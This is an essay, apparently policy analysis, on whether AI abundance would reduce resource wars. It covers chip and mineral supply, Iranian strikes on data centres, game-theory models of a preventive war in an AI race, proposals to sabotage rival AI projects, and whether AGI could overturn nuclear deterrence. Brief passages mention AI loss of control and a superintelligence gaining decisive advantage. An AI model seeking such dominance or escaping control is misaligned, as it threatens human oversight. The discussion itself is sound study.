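The best measurements of AI's effect on productivity come from science, where cheaper energy and materials would have to begin. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. At that rate, they could do 40 hours of work in about 33, or up to 21 percent more work in a 40-hour week.

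Much of the difficulty now lies in testing ideas. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI, so the average time saved among all scientists could be smaller.

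This helps explain why AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in laboratory science. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make and test a new battery material. In 2023 Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to predict about 380,000 stable new crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them by then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists materials science among the fields with the clearest breakthroughs, but describes experimental testing as expensive and slow.

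If half the time in a research project goes to thinking and half to experiments, AI that does all the thinking instantly will only double the project's speed. If experiments take a twentieth of the time, it can speed the project up twentyfold. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI models, includes scenarios of this kind. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and the largest possible gain is about sixteenfold, while laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. The sixteenfold figure assumes that AI automates every step that isn't physical, and research on fusion and batteries involves many physical steps.

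These limits may not last. AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing better ones, and robots could run them day and night. But James Zou, a Stanford scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still works mainly for some kinds of chemistry and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Studies of current models can't establish what a superintelligence with millions of robots would achieve, but they suggest that an AI could become extremely good at reasoning some years before it made many physical goods cheap.

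AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, illustrates the delay. DeepMind released it in 2021, and millions of researchers have used it. Yet in February 2026, the drug company Hassabis founded to build on it was still hoping to start clinical trials of its cancer drugs by the end of the year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*).

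### From discovery to cheaper goods

An invention then has to spread through the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

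Energy has similar bottlenecks. In the United States, a typical power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from first requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Fusion is further off, since no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. In the February interview, Hassabis still described breakthroughs in fusion and solar power as coming over the next 10 to 15 years. Data centres have increased demand for electricity, and so far this effect of AI is clearer than any effect on electricity's cost.

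The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2020, before anyone had advanced AI, mainly because manufacturers improved their products and built more of them. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary engineering could remove some of the motives for resource wars. But cheap solar power has not yet replaced oil in ships, aircraft or armoured vehicles, where an oil shortage would hurt a country at war most.

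Slow bottlenecks, such as the construction of power stations and factories, make it less likely that advanced AI would prevent a war over resources in the next few years, so a short delay would give up little protection in that period. But if this construction takes twenty years after advanced AI arrives, a five-year delay could postpone the eventual abundance by five years. Governments could make up some of the lost time by speeding up grid connections and building more laboratories during the delay.

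### When machines replace workers

AI that replaces human labour could weaken the opportunity-cost effect. If people's work becomes nearly worthless, they lose little income by joining a rebellion, however many goods the economy produces.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which employers can use either AI or workers for the same tasks. As long as they use both, the two must cost the same for the same work, so as AI becomes more productive and cheaper, the wages of the workers it can replace also fall. If an AI system can do for $2 what someone now does for $20, that person can no longer charge $20. The owners of scarce inputs to AI, such as specialised equipment, gain.

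In the earlier example, 1,000 people stayed at work instead of seizing a mine because they would have given up 2 million in wages for an expected prize of 1.5 million. If AI cut their wages from 2,000 to 500 a year, they would give up only 0.5 million, and fighting would become worthwhile. A government could restore the original deterrent by paying each of them the lost 1,500 a year, but only if they lost the payment when they rebelled.

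But the calculation leaves out the danger to their lives, which is a reason for peace under Drexler's reasoning. People who already have a good home, excellent medical care and plenty of free time have less use for a share of a mine and more reason to stay alive. Whether abundance makes a country that no longer needs workers more or less inclined to fight therefore depends on how much of it reaches ordinary people and whether they can rely on it.

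Governments might also become freer to fight. A state that gets its income from AI and its soldiers from robot factories doesn't need taxpayers or recruits, so its citizens lose much of their power to object. In his TIME profile of Hassabis, Perrigo asks what leverage people would have left to demand democracy. The aggressive petrostates Colgan describes are a worrying precedent, although his critics dispute the pattern. Norway has remained a peaceful democracy despite its large oil income, but it had strong institutions before it found oil.

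Leaders in Washington or Beijing would still have to consider the destruction of cities, power stations and data centres, but they might no longer face a public that could refuse to pay for the war or fight in it.

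## What would stay scarce, and what AI makes newly scarce

Some critics think AI will move scarcity elsewhere instead of ending it. They are certainly right in the strict economic sense, in which a good is scarce whenever its price is above zero. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that even a very rich society has to choose between, for example, training another AI system and relieving hunger. But states don't go to war just because a good has a price, so the objection matters for war only if what stays scarce is worth fighting for. That could be something nobody can make more of, something AI itself uses up, or an ordinary good that reaches only a few countries.

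### Goods that nobody can multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, but he never defined it clearly. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless their quality falls. Some are physically limited, such as old master paintings and natural landscapes. Others have a social limit, since a status symbol stops conferring status once everyone owns one, and enough visitors will spoil an undiscovered beach.

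Economic growth can't supply many more of these goods, so people compete for them based on their rank in something else, usually income. If two families bid for the last house on a lake, the richer one gets it, and would still get it if both became 1,000 times richer. The competition can waste a lot of effort. When more people earn degrees, employers ask for higher ones, and applicants study longer for the same number of good jobs. Hirsch called this competition a zero-sum game. Tyssedal thinks this is only roughly right, because the supply of some positional goods can grow a little, as when a pleasant suburb adds a few houses.

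States also compete for things that only one of them can have, such as the leading position in Asia or full sovereignty over a particular island or holy city. An arms race resembles the competition for jobs. If two rivals each spend 3 percent of GDP on their forces and both economies grow a thousandfold, neither gains an advantage, but both end up with far more destructive weapons.

Philosophers of work have imagined a machine that makes any product for free, and asked what people would want once everyone had one. Expensive shoes would no longer show that their wearer was rich. People who cared about status would want things the machine couldn't supply, such as handmade furniture, because human time would still be limited. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), value will likewise shift from usefulness to status as AI meets more needs, and proof of human involvement will become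 a luxury.

A contest over handmade furniture is harmless, but *Polycentric status contests* forecasts that zero-sum contests will become more prominent as societies get richer, and that rich societies will be less peaceful than many people assume. The danger between states depends largely on how leaders measure rank. Countries can compete through science, sport or space travel, and several can excel at once. Leaders who measure rank by territory or military dominance are much more dangerous, and Lebow's count of motives suggests that there have been many of them.

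Tyssedal applies Hirsch's ideas to AI in *The Mirage of Abundance*, a paper forthcoming in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*. Tyssedal argues that AI can't remove the limits Hirsch described, so it won't create the abundance that some hope will help to secure social harmony, and that every earlier vision of abundance has proved false too. People with powerful AI will therefore still have conflicting interests, and some will have an incentive to misuse it.

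This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to end conflict, but Hassabis doesn't, and the scarcity argument requires only that AI reduce it. If half the reasons for war disappeared, the world would be safer unless AI made the remaining disputes more dangerous. Tyssedal's point about misuse suggests that it might, since two states could still dispute the same island but with much better weapons.

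### Can wealth make up for rank?

Drexler answers part of this objection in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He thinks a vast increase in wealth would soften rivalry over rank to some degree, because a country could lag far behind its neighbour and still give all its people a high standard of living. He also expects information to make up more of what people want, and one person can use information without leaving less for others. He doesn't extend this reply to the desire for power over others. No amount of production can give everyone more of that power, since one side gains it only when another loses some independence.

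Drexler's own assumptions about wealth create a further difficulty. Suppose a country that now has 0.5 units of resources also claims an island, which it values for non-monetary reasons. Today it would drop the claim in return for a third more resources. If it tries to seize the island and fails, a ruinous war leaves it with 0.05 units, as in the earlier example. The table compares the largest chance of ruin it should accept for the island with the earlier figures for trying to seize 90 percent of all resources.

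| Value of resources | Prize | No expansion | Thousandfold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 90% of resources | 20% | 6% |
| Logarithmic | The island | 11% | 3% |
| −1/*c* | 90% of resources | 4.7% | 0.004% |
| −1/*c* | The island | 2.7% | 2.4% |

With logarithmic value, abundance makes the country more careful about the island as well, because it has much more to lose. Extra resources lose their value faster with −1/*c*, and abundance then has almost no effect on the gamble for the island, because the country values the extra wealth too little to be deterred much by the risk of losing it.

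The country also becomes harder to buy off. In the −1/*c* case, it would have accepted a third more resources before the expansion, but no payment would be enough afterwards, because it would already have nearly everything that resources can give it. Fearon thought money could often settle a dispute over something indivisible, but that would stop working if everyone had plenty of money. So the assumption that most strengthens Drexler's case for ordinary resources also weakens it most for territory and rank.

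Disputed territory is the positional good most likely to cause a war between great powers, since an army can seize it and allies may have promised to defend it. China's claim to Taiwan, for example, rests on sovereignty and national identity, so free energy would not weaken it. Disputes over holy places have caused plenty of bloodshed, but one is likely to become a great-power war only if outside powers back opposite sides.

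### Electricity, water and minerals

AI also increases demand for some physical resources. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and could use about 950 by 2030. Those totals are equivalent to constant demand of about 55 and 108 gigawatts. Companies are already waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and transformers.

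More efficient machines might not solve the problem. If an AI task takes half as much electricity but people run three times as many tasks, total use rises by half. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models the general case and concludes that a lower cost per unit brings abundance only if the limiting resource is no longer limiting after demand responds.

Still, electricity for data centres is a poor reason for war. Data centres use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity, and any large country can generate more at home. Disputes over it are mostly with residents, utilities and regulators. Water is a poor reason for war too. Candelon and colleagues report an estimate that data centres in Texas could use up to 399 billion gallons a year by 2030, up from 49 billion in 2025. At 50 cents a cubic metre, desalinating all of it would cost about $750 million a year, plus the cost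 of pumping it inland. By comparison, the five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025.

Minerals look more dangerous because one country often controls the supply. China refines about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some high-speed chips and power equipment. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and some carmakers had to halt production. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea that October, China suspended the gallium ban and its newest rare-earth rules, initially for about a year.

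Gallium isn't especially rare in the ground. Refineries that process aluminium ore can extract it as a by-product, and China dominates production mainly because its refineries did this cheaply and on a large scale. The world produces less than 1,000 tonnes a year, so even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost under $1 billion. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of GDP. A government facing a loss of that size might well subsidise a refinery, but it would be very unlikely to start a war.

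Japan went through such a shortage in 2010, when China reportedly held back shipments of rare earths during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea. Japan stockpiled rare earths, found ways to use less and financed an Australian producer. Over the next decade or so, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. A wartime blockade would leave less time to adjust. But a few dozen lorries could carry the world's yearly output of gallium, so a government can store several years' supply in advance, which Japan could not do with oil in 1941.

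### Advanced chips

Chips are much harder to replace. Boston Consulting Group and America's Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2022, and that South Korea had the rest. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47 percent by 2032 as other countries built factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. It relies on lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. A new chip factory can cost more than $20 billion and usually takes several years to build.

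The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines there. American policy has been erratic. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. If Copeland is right about expectations, a concession that Trump could reverse in his next announcement does little to reassure China.

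The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance on AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security that had expanded to 24 countries by June (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). In November, officials from ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The ten include Japan, South Korea and India, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The alliance can make its members less dependent on any one supplier, but Chinese leaders could see it as preparation for a wider embargo and respond by tightening their control of minerals, creating the kind of trade-security spiral Copeland describes.

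A chip embargo on China does less immediate harm than the oil embargo did to Japan, whose navy was going to run out of fuel. China can sail its ships and feed its people without the newest AI chips, and it makes many less advanced chips itself. China does lose ground in AI, but that becomes a reason for war only if its leaders think AI will decide the balance of power.

An invader would also gain little from seizing a chip factory, which needs foreign machines, chemicals, software and engineers and might stop working within days of an attack. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a buyer keeps buying instead of invading if an invasion would destroy enough of what the buyer wants, and an invasion to seize chip factories would destroy nearly all of it.

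Destroying a factory is much easier than capturing one, though, and export controls affect the incentive to destroy it. Suppose two rivals would each lose 10 percent of GDP if a chip factory in a third country burned down. Both want to protect it. If one of them is no longer allowed to buy the best chips, its own loss might fall to 3 percent while its rival's stays at 10. The fire would still hurt it, but would now leave it better off relative to its rival. Controls that slow a rival's progress in AI can therefore also weaken its interest in keeping the factory safe.

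Building more factories would reduce this danger by making each one less important. It wouldn't end the competition for computing power, because military advantage depends on having more of it than the other side. In that respect chips resemble Hirsch's positional goods, although the supply of chips can keep growing.

### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the damage forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments.

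More attacks and threats followed on both sides. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran that month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. On 31 March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced a cruise missile attack on what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Iran claimed to have destroyed it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In September, Amazon was still repairing its damaged sites in the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for their return and told customers to move their data to other regions.

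The RUSI analysts suggest that Iran may have wanted to frighten off foreign investors, disrupt daily life, make the war more damaging for America's partners and interrupt military work. It probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used those buildings. Armed forces do use commercial clouds. Ukraine, for example, runs its battlefield management system on one. An attacker that can't tell which buildings the enemy's army uses has a reason to hit all of them.

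The data centres were targets in a war that had begun for reasons other than computing power, much like the oil fields in what Meierding calls oil campaigns. Amazon's customers could move their work to another region, so losing one site mattered less than losing an oil field would. The stakes would be higher if a country kept much of its AI capacity in a few enormous complexes. The Emirates planned a 5-gigawatt complex, and OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of it, but Tom's Hardware reports that nobody had signed a lease more than a year later.

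Chip production has come under attack too. In January 2025, Ukrainian drones struck Kremniy El, a plant in the Russian city of Bryansk that makes microelectronics for the military, and the plant suspended work. Wars over older resources can also affect chip production by disrupting supplies of energy and materials. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war. Taiwan relies heavily on gas for electricity, and before the war it bought roughly 30 percent of its liquefied gas from Qatar, whose tankers pass through the strait. Qatar is also one of the largest producers of helium, which chip factories use for cooling.

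The greatest danger is probably an attack on a site that serves both civilians and a great power's armed forces. A state might destroy such a site to weaken its enemy in a regional war, and the great power might treat this as an attack on itself. Iran's strikes don't show whether a great power would react this way, because the United States was already fighting.

### Countries that abundance does not reach

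Even a good with no limit on its supply may not reach everyone. Tyssedal makes this point against Hirsch, who treated goods that growth can multiply as democratic wealth. Hirsch borrowed the term from the economist Roy Harrod, who distinguished democratic wealth, which everyone can have, from oligarchic wealth, which only a minority ever can.

Ownership and purchasing power explain much of the gap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* notes that a supplier with market power can charge far more than a good costs to make, even when that cost has fallen almost to zero. Total consumption can then be high while access remains very concentrated. AI infrastructure is already unequally distributed. In 2025, Oxford University researchers found AI-specialised data centres in only 32 countries.

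Some countries could end up poorer in absolute terms. A country might sell clothing and call-centre work abroad and spend the income on imported food and fuel. If AI halves the price of its exports but lowers the price of its imports by only 20 percent, it can afford 62.5 percent of its former imports. If import prices fall by 60 percent instead, it can afford 125 percent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which prices fall first. AI has so far advanced faster in office work than in growing food or producing fuel, so it is quite possible that such countries will be poorer for some years.

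Poverty of this kind could bring down governments, drive people to emigrate and cause civil wars, but it is unlikely to cause a great-power war directly. The poorest countries are too weak to attack a great power, and a great power that no longer needed their labour or minerals would have little to gain from attacking them.

A strong state that fell behind would be more dangerous. Russia, for example, depends heavily on oil and gas exports and has thousands of nuclear warheads. If its neighbours grew rich from AI while its own income shrank, it would still be able to threaten them. China could be in a similar position if the benefits went mainly to America's partners. The Trump administration says it wants to spread the economic gains from AI to partner countries, but this does not help countries that aren't partners.

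If the expansion were as large as Drexler imagines, a leader could share without giving up much. A leader with 1,000 units could give 1 percent of them to a rival with 0.5, which would make the rival 21 times as rich. But the leader could stop giving whenever it liked. A rival would be more secure if it owned the power stations, robots and AI systems itself, on its own soil. This is the most trustworthy way to share abundance, but a leader worried about its lead would be least willing to accept it, because those assets can also produce weapons.

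## How a race to build advanced AI could start a war

According to the race argument, states may start a preventive war over AI. A simple model based on Fearon's and Powell's reasoning shows how far power has to shift before attacking becomes rational.

### How large a shift leads to war

Suppose that two states compete for a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a region. One of them is declining. If it goes to war this year, it wins the prize for good with probability *p*₁. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to *p*₂ and stays there. War does lasting damage that costs it *c* a year, and it values each year's income at *d* times the income of the year before. It attacks if

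(*p*₁ − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p*₂ − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of going to war now. The right side is the best peace the rising state can offer. It can give up the whole prize this year, which is worth 1, but nobody can hold it to a promise about later years. Once it is stronger, it will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is *p*₂ − *c* a year, or nothing if *c* is greater than *p*₂.

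With *p*₁ = 0.5, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9, war now is worth 3 to the state. If its chance of winning is going to fall to 0.45, peace is worth 3.25, so it keeps the peace. If its chance is going to fall to 0.40, peace is worth only 2.8, so it attacks. It would attack to avoid any fall of more than about 8 percentage points in one year. But if the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 were spread over two years, at 5 points a year, the state would not attack, even though it would end up just as weak, because its rival could offer enough each year to make up for that year's loss.

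If AI will reduce the state's chance of winning to zero, peace is worth only 1 to it, and it will go to war unless the war would do it at least 0.4 a year in damage. A nuclear war would presumably do more damage than that, which is a good reason to expect peace. But in the formula, the worst peace leaves the weaker state with nothing. Leaders who expect a dominant rival to overthrow or kill them might value peace under that rival at −0.5 a year. They would then go to war if they expected less than 0.85 a year in damage, because even a ruinous war would seem better than submission.

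### Why a larger prize adds to the danger

Leaders can't know in advance whether a rival's AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain one. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 percent.

Suppose the balance of power stays even unless the rival gains such an advantage, in which case the other state gets nothing from then on. Let *v* = *p*₁ − *c* be the yearly value of war, and let the prize become *G* times as large after the first year. The state should attack if it puts the chance of a decisive advantage above

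(1 − *d*)(1 − *v*)/(*dGv*)

The table gives the result for *d* = 0.9 and an even chance of winning a war today, assuming that the losses from war grow with the prize, as they would if fighting destroyed the power stations and data centres that create the abundance.

| Yearly cost of war, as a share of the prize | Prize stays the same | Prize grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 2.6% |
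| 0.3 | 44% | 4.4% |
| 0.4 | never attacks | 10% |
| 0.5 | never attacks | never attacks |

If the prize stays at its current value of 1 and war causes losses of 0.2, a government that shares Delaney's estimate will attack, but one that agrees with the sceptical reader will not. If the prize grows tenfold, even a 5 percent chance is enough for war, because the rising state can offer its rival only what exists today, while the rival stands to lose a share of 10 in every later year.

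A guaranteed share would change this. With a tenfold prize and a cost of 0.2, a state guaranteed 30 percent of the prize every year would keep the peace even if it were certain that its rival would become dominant. If its leaders valued wealth logarithmically, a much smaller share would be enough. The scarcity argument and the race argument therefore both depend on whether shares can be guaranteed. Abundance makes a guaranteed share very attractive, but if nobody can guarantee the shares, it gives the weaker side more to fight for.

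*G* measures how much more leaders value the future prize, which may differ from how much richer the world becomes. Control over other countries might raise *G* a great deal, but cheap goods alone might not raise it much if Drexler is right that very rich people care little about further wealth.

### How AI might shift power that far

Delaney suggests several ways superintelligence could make one country dominant. That country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent weapons that nobody can resist, or find a way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems can copy themselves, so they could soon outnumber people as well as outperform them.

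The leader's advantage depends on how much progress it makes during its head start. If AI makes military research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. That would help in a war, but armies have often fought well with equipment more than five years behind their enemy's. If research becomes a hundred times faster, the same lead equals fifty years. Spying might erase much of the advantage, though, and the leader would still have to build the weapons its AI had designed.

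Those who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because China would have every reason to stop the United States before it won. Rendall and colleagues make a similar objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later give up part of it to work on safety. His plan seems to assume that China would watch the lead grow without attacking.

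Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 5, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But racing alone might provoke an attack or end in a loss of control over the AI. If these dangers reduce the value of racing alone to 3, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

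Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, found that a prisoner's dilemma could develop between the United States and China, but that cooperation becomes possible if both decide the risks of moving fast outweigh the benefits of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that the strategic situation changes when a model includes risks that accumulate as both sides advance, such as misuse or loss of control. Whether a government sees a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends mostly on whether it thinks winning would be safe or fears advanced AI itself.

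It isn't clear that the United States and China are both racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the United States keeps loosening its controls on chip exports, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But in 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders who take such statements seriously may decide they have to race too.

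### Sabotage and air strikes

A state that feared its rival's AI might try sabotage before war. The best-known version of this idea, which Delaney examines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival and to stop it by force, first with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres and then perhaps by bombing its computing and energy infrastructure. If every government knows this, none should try to get far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this scheme mutual assured AI malfunction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue of mutual assured destruction.

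The analogy to nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A nuclear state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival reaches superintelligence, when the decisive training run may look like any other. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but without proof it risks attacking a harmless project.

Sabotage might also fail. The Stuxnet computer worm reportedly wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. If a cyberattack on a data centre delayed a rival by just a few months, the attacker would soon have to choose between giving up and bombing. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war for such reasons and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

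American analysts have begun to discuss air strikes openly. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, published *Superpowers and AGI* with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes wants the US government to plan for extreme measures, including air strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China is about to reach AGI. But he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

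The Chinese-language site 华侨网 reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres. The site treated the proposal as a dangerous attempt to militarise a contest over technology. It also reported comments by William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called the idea of attacking data centres over what they might be used for in future extremely reckless and warned of a hot war between two nuclear powers. A think tank's report isn't government policy, but it gives Chinese planners a reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make it harder for Americans to tell how far China's AI has advanced.

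### Why a preventive attack remains unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), also at RAND, worked through three scenarios for such a war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged its probability low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This makes sense because a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new weapons to attack with, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may be stronger.

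The history of nuclear weapons supports the low estimate but gives less support to the comparison. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949. Some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman refused. In the early 1960s American officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but China tested a bomb in 1964 without being attacked. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. States have used force to stop a shift in power when they expected little harm to themselves, and have held back when the other side could do terrible damage in return, as both the United States and China can.

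Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

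Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found deep uncertainty. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials had enough information but didn't viscerally believe it.

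Leaders' disbelief in powerful AI may be keeping the peace. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from the RAND research on preventive attack that if the danger is greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI, experts who explain its importance to governments could make war more likely. But keeping governments ignorant is a poor solution. In the model, a state attacks once its estimate of the danger passes a certain level, and a dramatic demonstration could push an unprepared government past that level in a week. A government that had thought about the problem for years would at least have had time to look for a deal.

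### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon argues that a state is very hard to dominate if it can still destroy its rival's cities (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence only if it made possible a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and Fearon thinks both are very unlikely.

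A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons, and destroy them all at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one survived would be 26 percent. The real odds would be harder to calculate, because nobody could test the operation beforehand. A cyberattack that disabled every weapon at once would avoid the need to destroy each one separately, but Fearon expects governments to respond by isolating their nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks.

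The defender can also build decoys or hide weapons at sea. If a shield stopped every missile, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The United States is vastly richer than North Korea and has thousands more warheads, but it has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a conflict between great powers. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

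This is a strong argument against the idea that the first country to reach AGI could take over the world soon afterwards, but it depends on the defender having time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which would add a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US navy is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to serve for decades. In that scenario, before the last one was deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service life. Fearon mentions a suggestion that navies could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, but even that would take time.

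Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that anyone who assumes AGI could do anything imaginable can no longer say anything useful about policy. AGI would also have some firm limits, since no computer can predict a general's private coin toss. Fearon is more convincing about the next generation or two of AI than about systems far beyond human understanding.

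Even if deterrence survives, leaders may fear that it won't. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side suspects that the other is about to attack. The auction comparison suggests another danger, which Fearon doesn't emphasise. Nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care about the issue, and if both governments think AI will decide their survival, they will care about it more than almost anything else. Nuclear weapons might then not prevent a war over AI, even though they would protect each country from conquest.

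### Hidden capabilities and faster crises

AI could also lead to war by making it harder for states to judge one another's strength. Even AI developers often misjudge what their own systems can do, and a foreign government has much less information. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides could enter a war expecting to win. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's weapons. The victim would then overestimate its own strength, and the hacker couldn't correct the mistake without revealing how it got in.

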